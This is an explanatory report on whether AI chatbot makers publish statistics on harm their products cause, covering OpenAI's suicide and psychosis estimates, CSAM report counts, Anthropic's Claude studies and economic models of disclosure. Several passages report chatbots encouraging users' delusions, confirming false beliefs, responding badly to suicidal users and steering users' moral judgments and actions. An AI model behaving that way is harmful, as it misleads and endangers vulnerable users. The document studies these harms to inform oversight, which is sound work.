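# Why AI developers do or do not publish statistics on the harm their products cause

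## What a deployment harm statistic is

Companies that run AI chatbots keep records of users' conversations. In some of these, a user describes a plan for suicide, asks for help cheating a pensioner, or comes to believe, with the chatbot's encouragement, that her neighbours are spying on her. The company can search its records for such conversations and count them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already uses AI models to search millions of conversations for faulty responses and judge how each one affected the user.

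Hardly anyone but the developer can make that count. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, describes two methods outside researchers use instead. The group advised the family in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after months of ChatGPT use. Some researchers collect chats that users donate, but those users may differ from everyone else. Others have one AI play the user and another the chatbot, but checking how realistic the results are requires a large number of real chats. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* answers "We don't know" to each of a list of basic questions, such as how often chatbots defame people.

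Counting the harm its products cause helps a company find faults to fix, and a reassuring number is good publicity. But any number it produces could also be reported in the news or shown to a jury, which gives the company a reason not to count.

### The definition and its neighbours

A deployment harm statistic is a count or rate of harm, or of signs of harm, connected with a product in real use. The definition deliberately doesn't require proof that the product caused the harm. The American rule on medicines, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the eCFR, likewise covers any adverse event associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". If doctors and manufacturers had to prove the cause first, they would report very little, and patterns that point to a cause could go unnoticed. Collecting and analysing such reports on medicines already on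 sale is called pharmacovigilance.

Several other kinds of evidence resemble deployment harm statistics. An incident report describes one harmful event. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Those cases show that such crises happen, but not whether they affect one user in a thousand or one in ten million. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* likewise warns that its reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence" of side effects, partly because publicity affects how many people report. Databases of AI incidents are even less precise. For example, *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns* (2026), a single entry in a monitor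 run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combines several investigations of several chatbots.

A test score describes how a product behaves on prompts that testers wrote. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on more than 4,000 prompts. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert reached the parent. OpenAI objected that most of these tests may have finished before the parental controls switched on, which can take hours, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Neither argument establishes how often alerts fail in real families, which is the number a parent would want. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to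 know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists that failure rate among the unknowns, and only OpenAI could supply it.

OpenAI did publish usage figures that same day. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported, and nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. Usage figures describe exposure, and the second one is hard to interpret without knowing how many teenagers would have stopped without the reminder.

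An enforcement count measures actions the company took, such as banning accounts, removing items or filing reports. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent 75,027 reports about child sexual abuse material or child endangerment to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. OpenAI may file several reports on one user or one image, so the figure doesn't measure the number of offenders. If the figure had doubled, the cause could have been more abuse or more diligent searching.

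A causal estimate is the most demanding kind of harm statistic because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the product. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have caused those outcomes, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. Pooled trials can settle such a question in medicine, but nothing of that size exists for chatbots. IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026) reports that regulators dropped a warning about suicidal thoughts from a class of weight-loss drugs after pooled trials settled the question.

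### Three hard cases

In the autumn of 2024, Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, was anxious and sleeping badly. Before her death she told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Although she was struggling regardless of what the chatbot did, her conversations belong in a deployment harm statistic because a grave sign of harm appeared while she was using the product. Counting them does not establish whether ChatGPT made things worse, made no difference, or took the place of someone who could have helped.

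Leaving out anyone who was already ill would remove many of the people most at risk, and it would require a sorting that even clinicians find difficult. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines 185 accounts collected by a support group. About a third mentioned an earlier mental illness, 11.4% suggested that an existing illness had got worse, and 44.9% suggested a new one. But 54.7% of the people writing about themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of the relatives, partners and friends writing about someone else. The clinicians who read the accounts also agreed poorly on which illnesses were new (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Morrin and colleagues treat their numbers as an early signal and do not claim to show a rate or a cause.

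If a fraudster has a chatbot write the messages that empty a pensioner's bank account, the harm counts even though the victim never used the product, because the definition does not require the injured person to be the user. Such harm is hard to measure because the chatbot company may see only the drafting, while the bank sees only the loss. Dividing by the number of chatbot users would also produce a tiny rate, when pensioners want to know how many of the people targeted lose money. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with voice-cloning fraud in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Attackers do not identify themselves and failed attempts go unreported, so they had to use a broad population at risk, which they call "a rather weak denominator".

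The last case is a rise in reports caused by more searching. NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025, against 67,000 in all of 2024. The New York Times wrote of a flood of AI-made abuse images, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon and that, by Amazon's account, none of them concerned AI-made material. Amazon had scanned its model training data for copies of known abuse images, with a threshold so inclusive that many of the matches were false. The reporting form used the same checkbox for these matches as for AI-made material. For the full year, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI. Amazon sent 1.1 million of them, with no information anyone could act on.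 A little over 7,000 of the 1.5 million involved users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material.

The 485,000 was a correct count of reports. It was useless as a measure of AI-made abuse images, which is how people read it.

Publishing a harm figure can itself sharply increase the harm recorded in an incident database. When Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, the entries implied two instances in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, and one of them concerned OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

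### Numerator, denominator, period and severity

A raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely they use the product, and how often use leads to harm. To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues propose that every figure specify the population, the activity, the number of events and the period. The number of events is the numerator, and the number of users, messages, trips or miles is the denominator. Prevalence is the share of users, messages or views that show a given sign of harm in a stated period.

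Their own example shows why the denominator matters. They estimate that American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harm grew by two thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot, but the same arithmetic would apply to better data.

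In an invented example, 20,000 people use a small companion app in one week and send it 10 million messages in total. Software flags 1,000 of those messages as expressions of despair, each from a different user.

| Way of reporting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per message | 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 | 0.01% of messages |
| Per user | 1,000 ÷ 20,000 | 5% of weekly users |
| Per year | 1,000 × 52 | 52,000 messages a year |

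A press officer would choose the top row, and a plaintiff's lawyer would choose the bottom one. The annual total is calculated by assuming that every week resembles this one. It is easy to misread as 52,000 people, but if the same 1,000 users despair every week, it represents only 1,000 people.

The count also depends on how severe a message must be to be included. Suppose that 950 of the week's 1,000 messages are weary remarks, 45 express a wish to die, and 5 name a method and a day. A developer could then report either 1,000 cases or 5 for the same week.

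Researchers face the same choices in real studies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's picture of reality. Failing to correct a wrong statistic is a mild case, and confirming a delusion is a severe one. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations. Assuming a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, they calculated that even this small share would amount to 76,000 severe cases daily.

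The average also hides large differences between topics. Sharma and colleagues tracked two further risks, that users hand over their moral judgments or their personal decisions to the chatbot. Moderate or severe signs of at least one of the three risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If a company signs up more programmers, its overall rate will therefore fall even if the rate in conversations about relationships stays the same.

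### Distress, faulty responses and injury

A harm figure might support the claim that users show distress, that the product responded badly, or that the product caused injury. One of these claims can easily be true without the others. For example, a suicidal user may get an excellent answer, while someone who shows no distress may ignore a dangerous one. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarises a workshop that similarly distinguished harmful outcomes, the mechanisms that lead to them and the user's circumstances.

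Figures on distress reflect the users at least as much as the product, because any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this amounts to 1.2 million people a week and noted that America's mental health crisis predates ChatGPT.

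Figures on faulty responses measure something closer to the company's control. They often come from tests and are often given as relative changes. For example, OpenAI reported in 2026 that safe responses had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Such a percentage cannot be converted into a number of people who received a bad answer. Neither can scores on deliberately hard test cases, because their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

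Most published figures concern distress or faulty responses, and very few concern injury. Sharma and colleagues come closest. They searched for users who had acted on a false belief or expressed regret at having followed the chatbot, and found signs of distorted beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted actions in 0.018%. Apart from errors by the grading software, these are probably underestimates, since a person who is harmed after a conversation has no particular reason to tell the chatbot. The figures also lack a comparison with people who never used one.

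### Four decisions

A company must first decide whether to measure harm at all. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Such a company can truthfully say that it has no figure. Measuring creates a legal risk because each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant internal documents during the stage called discovery. One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that limits how others can use reported information against whoever reported it.

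Most harm figures for chatbots so far are voluntary disclosures, meaning that no law requires their publication. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 Google had released no figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, comparable to OpenAI's suicide figures. Economic theory suggests that such silence should hurt a firm. If the public takes silence as bad news, every firm except the worst gains by disclosing, a process known as unravelling. Securities law also applies a test of materiality, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

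A company that publishes harm statistics must choose which ones. The developer of the invented app could publish any row of its table, and the figures would be true. Selective disclosure means publishing true figures chosen to make the overall record look better than it is.

Finally, the company must decide whether to keep publishing. A single figure doesn't show a trend, and if a company stops after a good year, that year's figure remains its latest. A company that keeps publishing can also make new figures hard to compare with old ones by changing its definitions. OpenAI warned alongside its 2025 estimates that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones".

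## What AI developers have published about harm

OpenAI published those estimates on 27 October 2025, in a post announcing that an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, responded better to people in distress. The post covers three warning signs: possible psychosis or mania, explicit indications of suicidal planning or intent, and an attachment to the chatbot that may interfere with a user's relationships or obligations. For each sign, OpenAI estimated the share of weekly users who show it, the share of messages that contain it, and how much less often the updated model gave a faulty response.

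| Sign | Weekly users | Messages | People, if 800 million use ChatGPT weekly | Fall in faulty responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | about 80% |

OpenAI gave only the percentages. Journalists applied them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to calculate the numbers of people, as in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The three totals add up to nearly 3 million, but OpenAI noted that some users show more than one sign, so this sum counts some people more than once.

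The two suicide percentages also use different definitions. The percentage of users is based on explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the percentage of messages is based on explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If OpenAI had applied the broader definition to users, that percentage would presumably have been higher than 0.15%.

### How far the October figures can be trusted

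OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. It also explained that rare events are hard to count because software that catches most real cases will also flag some people who are fine. When real cases are very rare, these false alarms can outnumber them.

A hypothetical example shows how much detection errors could distort these figures. If 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it flags 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. A company that counted the flags without correcting for errors would report 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share of 0.07%. OpenAI didn't publish its software's error rates, so readers can't tell whether its figures are too high or too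 low.

The fall in faulty responses is hard to interpret because its size depends on the comparison. A faulty response is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines, and the 65% and 80% figures compare the update with the version of GPT-5 released that August. OpenAI also had clinicians compare the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. In a third comparison, software graded both versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, which means the share of faulty ones fell by 89%. OpenAI could therefore have accurately reported a fall of 39%, 65% or 89% for the same model and the same kind of conversation.

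None of these percentages shows how often ChatGPT gives a faulty response. The post is consistent with a failure rate of 1% or 10% among the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, which would mean 12,000 or 120,000 people. Even a published failure rate would depend on who graded the responses, since pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

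Still, OpenAI voluntarily published numbers that were bound to produce alarming headlines, and it was franker about their weaknesses than it needed to be for publicity. Platformer welcomed the release and hoped for updated data in six months or a year, to show whether the changes to the model had made the harms less common.

### What OpenAI published next

OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) four months later. It gives a new weekly user count, more than 900 million, and reports "encouraging engagement" with parental controls. About half of it concerns lawsuits, and it contains no new prevalence figure. At the October rate, 100 million extra users would mean another 150,000 people a week with signs of suicidal planning, but nobody outside the company knows whether the rate has changed.

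In May 2026 OpenAI described a change that lets ChatGPT consider earlier warning signs, including those from previous conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These are relative changes, reported without the starting rates. OpenAI described the dangerous conversations as "much rarer" than the safe ones but gave no number.

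OpenAI published more tests over the summer. When it launched a version of ChatGPT for under-18s in August, it promised in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) to "measure and publish what we are learning" and began adding results on teenage safety to its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In September, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a public test that OpenAI had built with more than 80 mental health experts. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Transluce, an independent tester, anonymised information about real conversations to make its simulated users more realistic.

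These tests are useful for comparing models, and other developers can run the public one on their own products. But the tests can't measure whether the number of users in trouble has fallen since October 2025.

OpenAI's first report on teenage use, in October 2026, was an obvious place to publish a figure on harm. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, less than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. The story doesn't give the number of teenage users, which is needed to convert that percentage into a count, or the share of teenagers who discuss suicide or self-harm. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week.

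OpenAI regularly publishes statistics on how people use ChatGPT in *Signals*, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses those data to chart growth across regions and languages. It has no matching series on harm, so the public can follow ChatGPT's growth far more closely than its effects. This does not prove that OpenAI is reluctant to publish such a series, because detecting suicidal intent is much harder than counting users.

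### Police referrals and a promised report

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that between July and September it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence. It did not publish an earlier quarter's figure for comparison, the number of conversations, a list of countries or the number of arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

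The figure counts enforcement actions, and it depends on where OpenAI sets its threshold. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff then review it in context because automated systems can miss "intent or nuance", according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. The company refers a case when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

OpenAI also claimed that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag, and his lawyer denies his guilt. Two cases out of more than 200 provide little evidence of how often the referrals are right.

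The Community Safety Report that OpenAI promised in the same post may be more useful. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. New editions will follow every six months, which would provide the regular publication that has been missing so far. But the stated subject is violence prevention "and other community safety issues", and Rijo notes that OpenAI did not list the figures it will include. OpenAI also did not promise to update the mental health percentages.

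The first edition's totals may also be hard to interpret, because they will mix months with and without a new safeguard. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence. That change arrives towards the end of the first reporting period.

### Figures that the law requires

OpenAI's longest-running series of harm statistics covers child sexual exploitation. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. A company can therefore comply with the law and report almost nothing if it never scans its users' uploads.

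OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content for the first half of 2026. The number of reports rose 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. ChatGPT gained many users over that year, so the number of reports per user may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Some cases also account for more than one report, because OpenAI sends supplementary reports when it learns more about the most serious ones.

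Changes in the law can also affect the number of reports. NCMEC received 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. It attributes the increase to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that expanded what companies must report, and considers the new total closer to the true scale of trafficking. A reader who didn't know about the Act could mistake the increase for a sharp rise in trafficking.

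Better software can also lower the number of reports. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new tool for detecting abuse images, announced in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. OpenAI estimates that the tool flags 48% fewer images than the old one but finds about as many that show abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. The number of reports would fall less if OpenAI's staff were already removing many of the false flags before filing.

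On the same day, OpenAI announced warnings that interrupt users who look for abuse material, along with 24-hour suspensions from ChatGPT. If the warnings deter people, reports should fall, but the total alone won't show whether fewer people looked for the material or there were fewer false alarms.

EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) compares the 2025 national total with 4,700 in 2023, and cautions that many of the reports do not establish what part AI played. The 400,000 is roughly NCMEC's 1.5 million minus Amazon's reports.

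The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, also requires OpenAI to publish regular counts of the content it restricts and the complaints it receives. These counts mostly cover what the company did, with very little about what happened to users, so they do not closely resemble a harm rate. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, hiding an item and closing the account behind it counts as two actions, and a warning to a user is recorded under suspension of service. The figures cover only the EU, and OpenAI cautions against comparing them across companies or years.

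### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about suicide but more about everyday reliance on chatbots. In June 2025 it released a study of emotional conversations with Claude. The study began with about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid accounts. Researchers used Clio, a tool in which AI models summarise and group conversations so that staff don't have to read them.

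People sought advice, coaching, counselling or company in 2.9% of the conversations. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Claude resisted a user's request in less than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone asked for dangerous dieting advice. Users tended to sound slightly more positive by the end of a conversation, but this is weak evidence about how they fared afterwards.

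Anthropic's 2.9% is the share of conversations that were emotional, and most of these were probably harmless or helpful. It can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is the share of weekly users whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning, a far narrower category.

The January 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues comes much closer to measuring harm. Severe distortions of a user's moral judgments occurred in about one in 2,100 conversations and severe distortions of a user's actions in about one in 6,000. Both were rarer than severe distortions of reality. One example of a distorted action is sending a partner, word for word, a message that Claude composed.

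Two further results were unflattering to the company. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to others, so a developer that relied on complaints would miss much of the problem. And among the conversations on which users chose to give feedback, the risky share grew between late 2024 and late 2025, a trend that a developer wanting only good publicity would have left out. The researchers could not tell why the share grew. The models may have changed, or people may have come to trust them with more personal matters. Users who give feedback are also an unusual sample.

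Both studies were research projects, and neither committed Anthropic to repeating the measurement. Anthropic does regularly publish enforcement counts on its Transparency Hub web page, including accounts it has banned, appeals it has upheld and reports it has sent to NCMEC. These counts have the same weakness as OpenAI's.

### Misuse reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish reports on criminals, propagandists and government hackers who use their models. These reports contain the companies' most vivid accounts of harm, but almost no figures on how often it occurs.

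OpenAI's February 2026 report is typical. It describes accounts that posed as law firms to target people who had already lost money to fraud, and a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who planned a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. Another group advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men and pressed them to make large payments. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that this scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

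That estimate is unusual because it counts victims, most of whom may never have used ChatGPT. But it covers only one scheme, and OpenAI would need to know about all the others to say how much fraud ChatGPT assists. Anthropic's August 2025 report has the same limits. It describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them. Google has published similar accounts of state-backed hackers using Gemini.

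Companies can include only the misuse they noticed in these reports. A developer with poor detection would have fewer cases to describe, and might look safer than a rival that searches hard. The reports also make the companies look a little better, because nearly every story ends with the company closing the accounts. They help banks, police and security teams learn what to look for, but provide almost no evidence of how common misuse is.

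### Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI

The other large chatbot companies have published much less. Google has published no harm statistics for Gemini, which is one reason Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's percentages to every other chatbot.

As long as OpenAI is the only company with a published figure, people apply its figure to other companies too, which is convenient for some and unfair to others. People mostly use a general assistant to get something done, whereas many Character.AI users talk to invented personalities for companionship, so the true rate there could easily be several times higher. Meanwhile, the press associates the bad news with ChatGPT.

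Meta has for years published figures on the prevalence of harmful posts on Facebook and Instagram, so it has less excuse than most AI developers for lacking methods to measure harm. Those figures don't cover what its AI assistant tells people in private conversations.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. It cited, in part, news reports and questions from regulators. It did not publish how often teenagers had discussed suicide with a character or how the characters had replied, although these figures would have helped parents and other companies judge whether such a drastic step was necessary.

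In January 2026 an outside campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, many of them altered photographs of real people. The group could make that estimate because Grok posted its images publicly on the social network X, where researchers could sample 20,000 of them. If the images had appeared in private chats, only xAI could have counted them.

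### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their main models. In the third edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The average fell partly because the questions were tougher and new companies were added, including xAI, which tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score, 14.

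The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. IBM scored 95, so a high score is achievable. But IBM sells its models mainly to other businesses and has no mass-market chatbot that teenagers confide in, so it had far less to lose by disclosing this information.

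## When silence should count as bad news, and why it often does not

Google, Meta and Character.AI have not published harm rates for their chatbots. Under the theory of unravelling, they would have done so long ago, because customers would take their silence as bad news. At least one of the theory's premises must therefore be false for AI.

### The unravelling argument

Suppose five companies sell similar chatbots. Each month, company A's chatbot is involved in serious harm to 1 in 10,000 users, company B's to 2, and so on up to 5 for company E's. Customers prefer safer products. They know the five rates run from 1 to 5, but not which company has which rate. Each company can publish its true rate or say nothing.

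If nobody publishes, customers can only assume that each company has the average rate of 3. This is unfair to company A, which has the lowest rate and can correct the assumption by publishing. Once it does, customers know that the best company is no longer among the silent ones, so they think worse of the rest.

| Round | Silent companies | Rate customers assume for them | Best silent company's response |
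|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 3 | A publishes its 1 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | 3.5 | B publishes its 2 |
| 3 | C, D, E | 4 | C publishes its 3 |
| 4 | D, E | 4.5 | D publishes its 4 |
| 5 | E | 5 | E gains nothing either way |

Even without a law requiring disclosure, Company D publishes a poor figure because customers would otherwise assume a worse one. Company E can stay silent, but its customers have already worked out its rate.

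Companies can all disclose at once instead of one at a time. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the others average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 wants to reveal theirs too. The average of the silent students then drops to 2.45, and the process repeats down to the lowest grades. Students who can follow this reasoning will all reveal their grades at once.

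*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that even a monopolist who will never see the customer again would disclose the quality of its product. Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says that a box contains "at least six", a sensible customer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the customer concludes that the box is empty.

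The reasoning in the apple example also applies to vague statements. When OpenAI calls dangerous conversations "much rarer" than safe ones, a reader as sceptical as Grossman's customer would assume the highest rate of harm that fits those words, but most newspaper readers don't.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best strategy is therefore to reveal everything.

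These results depend on several premises. The company must know its harm rate and be able to publish it for free. Outsiders must be able to check the figure, and a lower figure must mean a safer product. Customers must know all this, care about the harm, and draw the right conclusion from silence.

### When publishing is costly

Grossman warned that his result fails when disclosure is costly. Suppose that publishing costs each of the five companies as much business as a 1.2-point rise in its harm rate would. Company A still publishes, since its effective rate of 2.2 is better than the 3 that customers would otherwise assume. Company B publishes too, since 3.2 is better than 3.5. But company C stays silent, since publishing would give it an effective rate of 4.2, which is worse than the 4 that customers would otherwise assume. D and E stay silent for the same reason.

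The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia developed a general model of such costs in 1983, and Smith sets out a simple version. In it, each company's quality is a number between 0 (most dangerous) and 1 (safest), with every value equally likely. Customers pay whatever they believe the quality to be, and publishing costs c. Companies whose quality is above a threshold t publish, and the rest stay silent.

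The silent companies have qualities between 0 and t, so their average is t/2, and customers pay that for each of them. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way. It gets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't:

t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

If publishing costs 0.1, the worst fifth of companies stay silent and customers value each of them at 0.1. A company with a quality of 0.18 is undervalued, but publishing would leave it with only 0.08 after the cost. The most dangerous company is also valued at 0.1, although its quality is 0. If the cost reaches 0.5, no company publishes.

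The share of companies that stay silent is twice the cost of publishing because each company that joins the silent group is better than those already in it. This raises the group's average, which makes silence more attractive to the next company.

A cost in this sense has to fall on companies with good figures too. Embarrassment over a bad figure doesn't count, because the model already includes it as a lower price. Counting probably costs little for a large AI developer that already uses software to search its conversations. The legal cost could be much larger, since plaintiffs can use a published figure in court.

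Publishing can also hurt a developer when headlines report the number of people and not the rate. Suppose the safest chatbot in the industry has 800 million weekly users, and 0.05% of them, or 400,000 people, show signs of suicidal planning. A chatbot with a million weekly users and ten times the rate would have only 5,000. The largest developers may therefore have the most to fear from publishing, even if their products are the safest.

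Smith notes a common criticism of the model, that it assumes the cost is the same for every company. Legal costs probably rise with the harm rate, which would give the worst developers another reason to stay silent and the safest ones less of an excuse.

Smith also points out that a company would prefer to commit to never publishing its results if it could do so before learning them. Publishing helps companies that turn out better than customers expected and hurts those that turn out worse. On average these effects cancel out, leaving only the cost of publishing. AI developers therefore have some shared interest in a custom of not publishing, even without any agreement between them. Parents and regulators don't share that interest, because they would learn from the figures without paying for them.

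### When a company may not know its own rate

Companies also withhold facts that wouldn't help competitors. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. Its explanation is that investors can't be sure the managers have the information, and a manager who lacks it can't prove that. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops the idea further.

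Suppose there are 1,000 AI companies whose qualities again range evenly from 0 to 1, and that 900 know their harm rates while 100, chosen at random, don't. The 100 have to stay silent, and their average quality is 0.5. If the other 900 all published, customers would value every silent company at 0.5. A company that knew its quality was 0.1 would then do much better by pretending not to know.

As more bad companies hide this way, customers value the silent group less. The process stops when a company at the threshold is worth as much as the average silent company. With 100 honest companies, that threshold is a quality of about 0.24. About 216 companies below it hide among the 100, and customers value each of the 316 at 0.24.

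To find the threshold in general, let p be the probability that a company knows its rate. (Smith uses p for the probability that it doesn't, so the formulas in the slides look different.) The share of companies that don't know is 1 − p, and their average quality is 1/2. The share that know and hide is p × t, and their average quality is t/2. The threshold must equal the average quality of both groups together:

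t = [(1 − p)/2 + p × t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t].

Multiplying out gives p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p.

| Chance that a company knows its rate (p) | Threshold (t) | Companies in 1,000 that don't know | Companies that know and hide | Share of silent companies that are hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 500 | 207 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 100 | 216 | 68% |
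| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The worst companies can therefore protect themselves by claiming not to know their harm rates, as long as the claim is believable. Even when 99% of companies know their rates, the worst 9% of those can stay silent because customers can't tell them from the few that don't know. When 90% of companies know their rates (p = 0.9), the products of those that really don't are worth 0.5 on average, but customers value them at 0.24.

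In early 2025, AI developers could believably say that they didn't know how much harm their products caused. That excuse became much less believable once OpenAI's October estimates and the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues had shown that a developer can measure some harms. A small start-up may still lack the means to do this, but Google and Meta clearly have them.

An AI developer that publishes nothing could still say that it hasn't measured the harm. In Dye's model, chance determines whether a manager has the information, but an AI developer can decide whether to collect it. If customers know that measuring is easy, they should be as suspicious of a company that doesn't measure as of one that measures but doesn't publish. But holding such figures carries legal risk, so even a company with a safe product might prefer not to have them.

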